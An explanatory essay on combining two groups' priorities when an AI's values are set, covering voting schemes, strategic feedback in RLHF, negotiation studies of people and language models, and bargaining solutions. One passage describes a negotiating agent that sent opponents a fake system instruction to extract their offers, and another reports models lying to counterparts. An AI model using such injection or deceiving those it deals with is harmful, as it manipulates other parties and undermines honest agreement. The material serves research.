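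The proof assumes that the decisions are alike, that people's preferences are independent across decisions and across people, and that the designer knows how common each preference is. It also assumes that the total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each decision.

A one-off choice of an AI's values doesn't fit these assumptions well. Animals, privacy, religion and growth aren't four copies of one problem, and a single moral outlook may determine someone's answers to all of them. Nobody knows how often a typical group cares strongly, and a group that cares about only one question would have to report strong feelings it doesn't have about others. Most importantly, A can predict B's reports. Even if A could only rearrange its own four numbers, it could report 15 for animals and 60 for religious observance and still win both.

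The method might suit an AI that settles thousands of smaller disputes after its main goals are in place. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend their result to decisions spread over time, if people are patient enough. They also let people reject the whole set of results at the end and take the fallback instead. People can't reject results one at a time, because they could then lie selectively and opt out wherever the lie hurt them. So if a group wants the protection of a fallback when an AI's values are chosen, the fallback has to apply to the whole set of decisions.

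### Storable and quadratic votes

The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which don't require knowing how common each preference is. Voters get a stock of votes and decide how many to use on each question. In a simple version, everyone casts one ordinary vote per question and adds one bonus vote to a question of their choice.

Suppose 51 members of A and 49 members of B vote on the four questions. A's members put their bonus votes on animals, and B's put theirs on growth. B then wins growth by 98 votes to 51, while A wins the other three questions. A scores 95 and B 40, compared with 100 and 0 under majority rule. A minority of more than a third can win its favourite question this way, as long as the majority uses its bonus votes elsewhere.

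Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care about each question. Voters receive credits, and *v* votes on one question cost *v*² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, while the tenth costs 19, because nine votes cost 81 and ten cost 100. If each extra vote cost the same, people would put everything on one question. With rising costs, they do best to spread their votes in proportion to how much they care, provided they believe that each additional vote is equally likely to change the result.

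With 100 credits each, voting in proportion to their points gives A and B these votes:

| Question | A's votes | B's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of animals | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| Privacy | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Religious observance | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Speed of growth | 0.8 | 7.3 |

A wins animals and B wins the rest, for scores of 60 and 90. But if A can predict B's votes, it can win animals with 2 votes, privacy with 6 and religious observance with 4. This uses 56 credits and gives A 95 points and B 40. The case for honest quadratic voting therefore depends on having many independent voters who cannot plan around each other, and it fails if two organised blocs do the voting.

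### Tests with real voters

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006), in *An experimental study of storable votes*, tested storable votes with 182 students at two Californian universities. The students voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. Each had one ordinary vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer randomly set how much each student gained from winning each proposal, up to 100 points, and the students were paid according to the points they won.

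Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes raised the groups' gains by 38 percent with two voters and by 4 percent with six, but lowered them by 3 percent with three. Pairs gained most because two voters who disagree under ordinary voting always tie. In a group of three, ordinary voting already works well, and a voter with votes left over can win the last decision without caring much about it. Few students played the theoretically best strategy, but nearly all cast more votes when they had more to gain, which was enough to produce almost exactly the results theory predicted.

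In the experiment, voters' preferences were independent, and nobody knew what the others wanted. Real political disputes often don't meet these conditions. In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez surveyed 647 Californians about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot, on bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large bond issues. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by importance, as A and B do. Casella and Sanchez then randomly assigned participants to storable votes, with one bonus vote, or to a simplified form of quadratic voting. In the simplified form, a person could cast four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 or one of weight 2, each on a different proposition. To make the votes matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation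 supporting each proposition that passed.

Both systems produced the same four results as majority voting. To see how other electorates might vote, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group of participants. They scored each voting system on a scale where 0 percent means deciding at random and 100 percent means that every proposition goes to the side with more points. They also tried several assumptions about how people would use their votes.

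| Group | Majority voting | New system | Simulations with a minority victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storable votes | 71 percent | 85 percent | 35 percent |
| Quadratic voting | 94 percent | 98 percent | 30 percent |

The average gains are encouraging, but the differences between the systems were not statistically significant. When the simulated voters used the votes participants had really cast, total welfare also fell in 28 percent of the storable-vote simulations with a minority victory, and in 36 percent of the quadratic ones. One reason is that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40 percent chose the single heaviest vote, although, based on their own points, only 24 percent should have.

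The study also shows how hard it is to check such systems. Casella and Sanchez didn't pay people for dividing their points honestly. The simplest reward would have paid participants for the points they placed on propositions where their side won, which would have led them to move points to the least contested propositions. The measure of welfare therefore relies on answers that nobody had a reason to falsify, but people would have a reason to falsify their answers to a survey that set an AI's goals.

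### Collusion and false identities

In quadratic voting, each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last, so people can gain influence by agreeing to split their votes. Suppose Ann cares only about animals and Ben only about privacy, and each has 100 credits. Alone, each can cast 10 votes on their own question. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both questions, together they cast about 14 votes on each. Both gain influence and everyone outside the agreement loses it, although neither Ann nor Ben cares more about anything than before.

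False identities work in the same way. A person with 100 credits who registers as four people with 25 credits each gets 20 votes on one question instead of 10. If every identity comes with a full 100 credits, the person gets 40. With storable votes, a person gains nothing by dividing a fixed stock among several names, but still gains by registering for additional stocks. Either system would need a reliable way to check that each participant is one real person, and AI systems that can run many convincing accounts make that check harder. In bargaining between groups, if every party has equal weight, a group can double its influence by splitting into two parties.

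To prevent collusion, Jackson and Sonnenschein's procedure checks whether people's reports are correlated more than chance would explain, and replaces those that are with random ones. When there are many decisions, colluders gain almost nothing. But this works only because the procedure assumes that honest people's preferences are independent. Members of A share a moral view, so they would look like colluders even if they reported honestly.

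### Strategic feedback in AI training

Developers who train language models on human feedback mostly assume that raters answer honestly. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters start to rate strategically once they understand how the developer combines their ratings. This matters little if a rater only wants to be paid, but much more if the ratings decide how a widely used model discusses abortion or animal farming.

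Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic rater can make a model almost worthless to the group. In their example, a rater who disagrees with all the others gains enough influence to do this by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody cares about. They also prove that, with *k* raters, any method under which nobody can gain by lying may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since such a method must either obey one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options.

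Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves only a small incentive to lie. The developer estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median on each feature, allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates. A rater who is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. Under certain assumptions about the data and the raters, the model approaches the best possible one as the number of raters and comparisons grows.

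The median would not help A and B trade, because it keeps exaggeration from affecting the result by ignoring how strongly raters care. If A has 51 percent of the raters and each of the four questions is a separate feature, the median matches A's preference on all four, as a majority vote would.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training schemes based on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which people pay according to how much their reports change the result for others, so each person acting alone does best by reporting honestly. Casella and Sanchez point out that such mechanisms are open to collusion and can bankrupt participants. They also tie influence to wealth. Another approach gives more weight to raters who prove accurate over time. This makes more sense for traffic reports on a navigation app than for values, since A and B disagree about what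 an accurate answer would be.

### Inferring intensity from behaviour

An AI might infer what people care about from what they do instead of asking them. *Lying in negotiations* suggests looking at a party's history and reactions, or at its code if the party is a machine. Past behaviour is harder to fake than a report. Members of A who gave up meat years ago, at some personal sacrifice, have given better evidence of their concern than a number on a form would.

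But this protection weakens once people know the AI is observing their behaviour. Those who want more influence can then use purchases, donations and protests to exaggerate how much they care, and the rich can afford more convincing displays than the poor. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the general pattern, in which a deployed system changes the behaviour it later learns from. A designer could use only behaviour from before people knew they were being observed, but that record would grow out of date and would miss anyone too young to have one.

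Behaviour can also mislead when nobody is trying to deceive. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often express no real preference. An AI that treats every choice as evidence of how much someone cares would then give weight to opinions that people made up on the spot.

People might instead have AI delegates report their priorities for them. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models as advisers that knew a number and whose goal was to get a listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount. By default, the models reported the true number plus that amount. A listener who knew the amount could subtract it to recover the true number, so this kind of exaggeration does no lasting harm. But the stronger models could also work out the deliberately vague messages that game theory recommends, once told how many different messages to use.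 Vagueness gave the models no advantage in this test, so we can't tell from the result how delegates would behave when vagueness was to their advantage.

If an AI could read people's values directly, false reports wouldn't work. But people could still gain by changing their values, for example by joining a movement that trains its members to find every concession unbearable. Reading people that closely would also prejudge one of the disputed questions, which is how much privacy people should have. An AI that searches private messages to learn how much groups A and B care about privacy has chosen a privacy policy before either group has bargained over it.

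## Finding the trades: evidence from human and AI negotiators

Even honest parties can miss a good trade. If A and B bargain directly instead of entering their points into software, each has to work out what the other cares about most, and both may settle for an even split because it looks fair. Psychologists have studied for half a century when people do better than this, and researchers now run similar tests on language models.

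### How experimenters score a negotiation

In the standard laboratory task, two people play roles such as recruiter and job candidate and must agree on several issues, like salary, start date and location. Each has a private table showing how many points every possible outcome is worth. The tables give the players different priorities, so the best deals involve trades. The experimenter, who wrote both tables, can calculate the best possible deal and compare it with the one the players reached.

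*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) scores a deal by adding the two sides' gains over their fallbacks and dividing by the largest total gain that any deal could produce. For A and B, with an even split as the fallback, the largest total gain is 50 points, from the package in which A decides on animals and B on everything else. The simple trade worth 77.5 points to A and 65 to B gains 42.5 points, so it scores 85 percent. The package worth 75 and 70 is on the frontier but scores only 90 percent, because the measure adds A's points to B's and another package has a higher total. Experimenters can justify adding the points by paying both players the same amount for each one, but nobody can do that for A and B.

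Other studies ignore the fallback and divide the players' total score by the largest possible total. By that measure, an even split between A and B already scores 67 percent, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### Expecting the other side to want the opposite

*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies in which most people began a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Psychologists call this the fixed-pie perception. A negotiator for A who makes this mistake assumes that B also puts 60 points on animals and only 5 on growth. The negotiator therefore sees no point in offering B the decision on growth in return for the decision on animals, because B would surely refuse. If B's negotiator reasons the same way, they split everything evenly, and A gets 25 points less and B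 20 less than under the package worth 75 and 70.

Many people correct the mistake as they talk. Thompson and Hastie found that most of the learning happened in the first few minutes, and that people who learned early earned more than those who learned late. In *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, they found the same initial assumption in people's numerical estimates, ratings and comments while thinking aloud, so the finding doesn't depend on one way of asking. Negotiators who kept underestimating the possible gains did worse than those who judged them accurately. But people who read the other side well may also be better negotiators in other ways, so correcting the belief alone might not recover the whole loss.

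People also fail to notice when they want the same thing. Suppose A and B both favoured strong privacy, but each assumed the other opposed it. They might settle on a halfway policy worth 10 points to A and 15 to B, when the policy they both wanted was worth 20 and 30. Thompson and Hastie found that a substantial number of negotiators made this mistake, and that it was unrelated to the fixed-pie perception. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and concluded that such agreements are pervasive. Some people accepted them even after realising their interests matched. Anyone collecting positions for an AI's values could prevent the simplest cases by checking for shared positions before bargaining starts.

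### Concern for the other side

*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, tested whether negotiators find more trades when they care about each other's results. When resistance to giving ground was high or unknown, negotiators who cared about both sides were less contentious than selfish ones, did more problem solving and reached higher joint outcomes. When resistance was low, concern for the other side brought no such advantage.

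The example of A and B suggests why. Two considerate negotiators who dislike conflict can quickly agree on an even split, and then neither has a reason to look further. If each instead insists on at least 70 points, an even split is not enough. Of the 16 ways to give each question wholly to one group, only the package worth 75 and 70 gives both groups at least 70. They will find it only if they keep rejecting easier answers without turning hostile. If both insist on 80, they can't reach a deal, because no package gives both groups that much.

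This makes it risky to choose negotiators, human or AI, for their agreeableness. A delegate that wants everyone to be satisfied may stop at the first proposal that nobody strongly objects to.

### Offers that cover several questions

The most direct way to find a trade is for each side to tell the other its priorities. That takes trust, because a dishonest party can exploit what it learns, as A did when it nearly copied B's points and raised its own score to 87.7. *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021) examines what negotiators can do without that trust. They can make a series of offers that each cover more than one issue, and watch how the other side responds.

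The table shows how this could work for A and B. Each group starts by demanding everything. At each turn it gives up the question it cares least about among those it still claims, and it accepts any offer at least as good for it as the next one it would make.

| Offer | Questions given up so far | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | none | 100 | 0 |
| B's first | none | 0 | 100 |
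| A's second | growth | 95 | 40 |
| B's second | animals | 60 | 90 |
| A's third | growth, religious observance | 80 | 60 |
| B's third | animals, religious observance | 75 | 70 |

A's next offer would give up privacy as well and leave A with 60, so A accepts 75. The groups have reached the frontier without revealing any points. If B had made the first offer, the same rule would have led to 80 for A and 60 for B, which is slightly inside the frontier. Attentive negotiators can do better than this mechanical rule, since B can guess from A's second offer that A cares little about growth. A could try to mislead B by conceding in a false order, but this is riskier than a false report because B might accept the offer.

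In a meta-analysis, Yao and colleagues found that negotiators who made more multi-issue offers achieved higher joint gains, even after allowing for how much information they shared. Among earlier studies of people who chose their own style of offer, one had found a positive relationship, one a negative relationship and one none. In a second study, senior managers with less trust made more multi-issue offers. The offers helped most when managers considered each package as a whole instead of issue by issue. These managers understood the other side's priorities better and gained more.

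A third study confirmed experimentally that low trust leads people to make package offers. The evidence that these offers help comes partly from older experiments that Yao and colleagues cite, in which negotiators who had to make package offers did better than those who had to settle one issue at a time. For example, if A and B first agree on a halfway policy for animals, B can no longer offer A the whole decision on animals in return for the decision on growth.

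Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, compared pairs with larger groups in three studies. The larger groups reached outcomes as efficient as those of pairs, although more parties might be expected to make packages harder to find. People in the larger groups also began with weaker fixed-pie perceptions and looked for joint gains more actively, perhaps because it is harder to see several people as one's exact opposite. These results are encouraging for a negotiation among a few representatives, but they are weak evidence about one among millions of people.

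### Many items and a predictable total

Economic theory offers another reason to bargain over everything together. In *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (2016), Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing describe Alice, who owns rugs that Bob might buy. Alice values each rug at either 0 or 8, Bob values it at either 2 or 10, and each knows only their own values. They should trade every rug except those that Alice values at 8 and Bob at 2.

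With a single rug and all four combinations equally likely, Alice and Bob have the same problem as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller. Even the best voluntary procedure misses some good trades and so loses about 5 percent of the possible gain.

Now suppose there are four rugs, and each of the four combinations occurs exactly once, but neither person knows which rug has which combination. Both then know that the right trades will produce a total gain of 14, with 10 from one rug and 2 from each of two others. If they bargain over each rug separately, there is still no efficient equilibrium. Alice would have to price each of the two rugs she doesn't want at 2 or less to sell them both right away. She would rather ask for more, hoping to sell Bob the one he values at 10 first.

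If Alice can price whole bundles, the problem disappears. She offers Bob the two rugs she doesn't want plus his choice of one of the others, for a single price. Bob picks the third rug that he values at 10. The bundle is worth 22 to him and 8 to Alice, so a price of 15 would give each of them a gain of 7. Jackson and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this kind of bargaining is efficient, although the price depends on how patient the two are. Since both know the total gain, they can bargain over shares of it, and misleading each other about individual rugs only reduces that total.

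This procedure doesn't need a designer who knows how common each valuation is, unlike the linking procedure that requires each person's reports to match a quota. With many independent items, the total becomes fairly predictable without anyone fixing the combinations in advance. Jackson and colleagues extend their result to totals that the parties know only approximately, if the parties make occasional small mistakes. They suggest this could help explain why strikes are so rare even though labour contracts cover many uncertain matters. The average American worker has lost about 20 minutes a year to strikes since 1990. Other explanations are possible, including weak unions.

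A and B would find it harder to meet the conditions because their questions are too few and too closely related to make the total gain predictable. Alice and Bob can also use money to divide their gain, but A and B would need some other divisible good, such as a share of the resources that the AI produces. Thirty yes-or-no questions would produce more than a billion possible bundles, so software would have to do much of the searching.

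### What assigned points leave out

Laboratory negotiators are often students, but Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students performed about as well as professional negotiators. The point tables may be a more serious limitation, because they make laboratory negotiations less like disputes over values.

A student playing a recruiter knows exactly how many points an earlier start date is worth. Members of A would have to decide whether animals matter three times as much to them as privacy, and might give a different answer next week. The student also gives up nothing personal by conceding the start date, whereas someone who believes that factory farming is an atrocity may regard any concession on it as a betrayal. Some people refuse to trade such values at all. Unlike the student, a group's representative would also have to defend the deal afterwards to thousands of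 people who trusted them to hold firm.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people can find a trade than about whether they would accept it. Assigning points may also exclude some trades, since real parties can invent policies that aren't in the table.

### How language models compare with people

AI negotiators also work with assigned priorities, so their task is much like the laboratory one. Zhu and colleagues gave a job negotiation with several issues to 23 pairs of business students and to pairs of agents running the same language model. In some runs, they also gave the models planning aids that tracked what the other side seemed to want and set goals for each round. The table shows the average share of the largest possible joint gain that the pairs reached.

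| Negotiators | Without planning aids | With planning aids |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87 percent | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 96 percent | 97 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 percent | 94 percent |
| Grok-3 | 85 percent | 96 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 percent | 86 percent |

The best of these 2025 models already found more of the available gains than people who had just finished a negotiation course. The planning aids helped the weaker models most, and no model that used them did significantly worse than the students. This fits the evidence from human negotiators that missing the other side's priorities is a major cause of poor deals. However, two copies of one model may understand each other unusually well, and A and B might not choose the same model.

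A simpler benchmark tests whether models fall back on an even split. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) have two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent gets 2 points for each unit of the first good and 1 for each unit of the second, and the other agent's values are reversed. Splitting both goods evenly gives each agent 150 points. If each agent instead takes all of the good it prefers, each scores 200, so an even split achieves 75 percent of the best total.

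Albayaydh and Zhao ran this test on two small Llama models, with 30 trials for each model and condition. When the agents talked freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75 and 76 percent, almost exactly what an even split would give, though the comparison is approximate because the valuations varied between trials. The agents still made some small trades. In one trial they agreed that an agent would get 60 units of one good and 40 of the other, which could have raised the total to 320 under the standard values.

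When the agents had to state their offers in a fixed format, every trial ended in a deal, and the averages were 76 and 84 percent. If both agents gain equally, 84 percent means each gets about two-thirds of its preferred good. Adding software that checked each message made the results more consistent but hardly changed the larger model's average. These models are far weaker than those in *PieArena*, so their tendency to split goods evenly may not carry over to stronger models.

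Negotiators can score well on average but rarely reach a perfect deal. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. The models agreed easily, but Claude reached the frontier only 21.2 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5 percent. Claude's agreements were often lopsided, so its rate of deals that were both efficient and fair was 8.5 percent, close to GPT-5.4's 8.1 percent.

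Finding the best trades remains difficult in larger groups. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then repeated the games with language models. Each player privately valued the colours differently, except for green, which everyone valued equally. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the best possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 percent. Programs written for the game, which estimated the chance that another player would accept each offer, achieved 74 to 80 percent across all versions.

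People and GPT-4o reached similar totals through different behaviour. GPT-4o made generous proposals that its copies usually accepted, while people made proposals that looked fairer but were refused more often. Each game had nine proposals, and each proposal could swap only one colour for another, so nobody could offer a package. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. But Albayaydh and Zhao also had three agents try to share out five tasks, and only 4.2 percent of those trials produced a usable result.

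### Warmth, firmness and trickery

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues organised a competition in which people from around the world wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in performance came from the instructions. The agents bargained over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair, and the first two allowed trades across issues. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations.

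Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, and in the negotiations with several issues they earned more points and created more joint value. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and no longer created significantly more value. Warmth seems to have helped mainly by keeping the other side from walking away, not by revealing better trades. Agents with more dominant instructions claimed more when they reached a deal.

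MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that show how these traits can combine. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and it struggled to gain much because other agents so often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It reached deals, created joint value and claimed a good share for itself. Its approach resembles the combination of concern and resistance in the 28-study meta-analysis, although it showed concern for the other side partly as a tactic.

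In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. Poor alternatives would therefore both lower the terms a group can demand and give the other side less reason to be civil.

Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from first to last and promising that the answers would stay hidden. Many people would recognize the trick, but language models have learned to follow instructions. For A and B, such a trick could be worth more than any skill at finding trades, because if A's delegate got B's delegate to reveal B's points, A could write the report that nearly copies them.

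### Who gains from a stronger agent

A stronger agent may be better at claiming the gains from trade as well as finding better trades, so a group may have reason to worry about the quality of the other side's delegate. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, examined both effects in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand would be.

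The models reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible gain, before subtracting losses from delay. The strongest models captured 98.9 percent and the weakest 91.0 percent. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of their negotiations, while the strongest never did. Negotiations took nearly three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for theoretically ideal bargainers. When time is valuable, the delay could destroy 21 to 34 percent of the gain.

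Stronger models also tended to claim more when both sides used models from the same company. Swapping which side had the stronger model shifted about 17 percent of the gain from one side to the other. If only its opponent upgraded, a group would lose roughly half that amount, and its share would fall from 50 percent to 41.5 percent. The total gain would have to grow by about a fifth to make up for this, but it grew by less than a tenth between the weakest and strongest models. On these figures, upgrading both delegates would help both groups, but upgrading only A's would leave B worse off than before.

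Across companies, capability predicted the division less well. When two copies of a model faced each other, the buyer's average share was 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 percent as a seller against other companies' models. Giving both groups the same model would not make the negotiation fair if that model bargains better in one role than in the other.

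Instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient it should be, and this setting accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that their experimental design explained. Whoever writes the delegates' instructions could therefore influence the bargain more than whoever chooses the models.

Results against people also depend on the task. When Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 bargain with business students over a price, it took 60.3 percent of the gain on average. In a negotiation over several issues, where GPT-5 had planning aids and the students had extra coaching, it took 46.2 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from an even split.

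Deception may explain part of the advantage. In contests between models, Zhu and colleagues found that agents that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the gain, about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Several models also lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23.3 percent with several issues to 50.4 percent with price alone. The exact rates are uncertain because language models identified the lies, though Zhu and colleagues checked those judgements against people's. They suggest that bargaining over price alone leaves more room for claims nobody can check, such as a supposed offer from someone else. Negotiating several issues as a package may therefore reduce lying as well as allow trades.

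### Training that changes how models bargain

Developers often train models on human preferences to be helpful and polite, which could make the models give in too early in a negotiation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats excessive politeness as a known bias of models trained to follow instructions. The researchers instead rewarded models for the economic gain they secured, and the models learned to open with aggressive proposals and hold out with counter-offers.

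*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a change that matters more for logrolling. In tasks that required trading low-priority resources for high-priority ones, a small model often conceded too much once the other side resisted, but after reinforcement learning, models conceded more selectively and protected their top priorities. In price haggling, they also began using phrases such as "final offer", which appeared in 13.3 percent of messages. In the 28-study meta-analysis, firmness was associated with better joint outcomes when negotiators also cared about the other side. Without that concern, firmness may only make a deal harder to reach.

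Other training can have the opposite effect. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) tested models in a game where one agent holds some money and another asks for it. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 conversations in which people try to persuade each other. After this training, the share of its money that the model gave away as holder rose from 12.4 to 83.5 percent, and its success rate in that role fell from 90.0 to 14.3 percent. The training was meant to make the model persuasive, but the model instead became easy to persuade, perhaps because people in such conversations often end up agreeing.

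Human feedback doesn't have to weaken a negotiator if people judge the bargaining itself. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to compare transcripts of AI agents buying goods. People cared about whether the buyer got the desired item as well as how much it paid. A score combining the two predicted their choices better than profit alone did, and models negotiated better when given this score as feedback. Someone choosing a delegate for A might likewise care more about whether it secured the decision on animals than about its total points.

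None of these experiments compares how the same model bargains just before and after general preference training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models from before and after such training, but the models predicted people's choices in games instead of playing themselves. In games with several rounds, including bargaining, the earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the preference-trained version did better, by about four to one.

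Shapira and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches models to expect behaviour people approve of, whereas real bargainers bluff and retaliate. Designers who used models trained this way to rehearse a negotiation between A and B might therefore overestimate how cooperative both groups would be.

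## Choosing one package among many efficient ones

Two groups can find every worthwhile trade and still disagree about which package to adopt. A prefers the package worth 77.5 to A and 66.25 to B, while B prefers the one worth 75 to A and 70 to B. Both packages are on the frontier. Economists have proposed many bargaining solutions for such cases, and four of the best known give four different answers for A and B.

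### Deriving the frontier

We can find the whole frontier by starting with B deciding every question, which gives A 0 points and B 100. We then give the questions to A one at a time, in descending order of how many points A gains for each point B loses.

| Question given to A | A's points | B's points | Ratio | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | – | 0 | 100 |
| Treatment of animals | 60 | 10 | 6 | 60 | 90 |
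| Religious observance | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | 75 | 70 |
| Privacy | 20 | 30 | 0.67 | 95 | 40 |
| Speed of growth | 5 | 40 | 0.125 | 100 | 0 |

Any other order lowers B's score more than necessary. If A took privacy before religious observance, A would score 80 and B 60, but a package on the frontier gives A 80 and B 62.5. The totals in the table are the frontier's corners. Splitting a question between the groups produces scores on the straight line between neighboring corners.

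### Four rules and four answers

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes all four rules. Suppose again that the fallback is an even split, worth 50 to each group.

The simplest rule picks the package with the largest sum of scores. The sums at the five corners are 100, 150, 145, 135 and 100, and no point on a line between two corners has a larger sum than both of them. The rule therefore picks the package that scores 60 for A and 90 for B.

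Under the other three rules, A decides on animals, B decides on privacy and growth, and the groups share religious observance. If A gets a fraction *s* of religious observance, A's gain over the fallback is 10 + 15*s* and B's is 40 − 20*s*.

The Nash solution is the package with the largest product of gains. The product is 400 + 400*s* − 300*s*², which is highest when *s* is two-thirds. At that point, A scores 70 and B scores 76.7.

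The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its best possible gain. A's best package that leaves B with 50 is worth 88.3 to A, a gain of 38.3. B's best package that leaves A with 50 is worth 91.7 to B, a gain of 41.7. Setting (10 + 15*s*)/38.3 equal to (40 − 20*s*)/41.7 gives an *s* of about 0.80, and each side gets 57 percent of its best possible gain.

The equal-gains rule, which economists call egalitarian, sets 10 + 15*s* equal to 40 − 20*s*, so *s* is six-sevenths.

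| Rule | A's score | B's score | A's share of religious observance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 60 | 90 | none |
| Nash | 70 | 76.7 | 67 percent |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 72.0 | 74.0 | 80 percent |
| Equal gains | 72.9 | 72.9 | 86 percent |

An example in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) shows how maximising the product of two people's gains can give a different result from maximising their sum. Bill and Jack barter their belongings without money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. Bill values the ball at 2 points and Jack values it at only 1, so if Bill kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4. That would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56. The product favours the person who has gained less, because an extra point increases a smaller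 gain by a larger proportion.

### The axioms behind each rule

Economists usually defend a bargaining solution by listing axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have, and proving that no other rule has all of them. Nash used four:

- No other available package is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Multiplying all of one side's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the package.
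- If some packages become unavailable but the chosen one doesn't, the rule still chooses it.

The proof rescales the gains, dividing A's by 20 and B's by 26.7, so that the package worth 70 and 76.7 counts as a gain of 1 for each side. On this scale, no available package has gains that add up to more than 2. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the two sides would be in identical positions, so an efficient rule would have to give each of them 1. Removing the packages that were not really available leaves the chosen one in place, so by the last axiom the rule must still choose it.

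The last axiom is the controversial one. Suppose A learns that it can't have any say over privacy, while the fallback stays at 50 each. None of the four rules gave A any say over privacy, so the Nash solution doesn't change. But the most A could hope for falls from 88.3 to 77.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution cuts A's score from 72.0 to 68.7. Some people think a side with less to hope for has a weaker claim, while others think removing packages nobody was going to choose shouldn't change the result. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985), which applies bargaining theory to principles of justice, argues against Nash's axiom.

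Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four axioms also leads to a single rule. They kept three of Nash's axioms and replaced the last with a requirement that you shouldn't end up worse off if new packages become available and the other side's best possible result stays the same.

The Nash solution fails this test. Suppose each side can gain up to 100, and the best compromise gives 75 to each. Then someone discovers a package that gives one side 100 and the other 70. The Nash solution switches to it because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75, so one side loses 5 points even though the discovery only added options. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would instead use a lottery between packages to give each side an expected gain of about 76.9.

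The equal-gains rule goes further, since adding a new package to the options never makes anyone worse off under it. This matters for an AI that may keep discovering new policies, because under the other rules a group might have reason to discourage the search or hide a promising idea. But the equal-gains rule's result depends on how each side's scores are scaled, and it can select a package that could still be improved for one side without making the other worse off.

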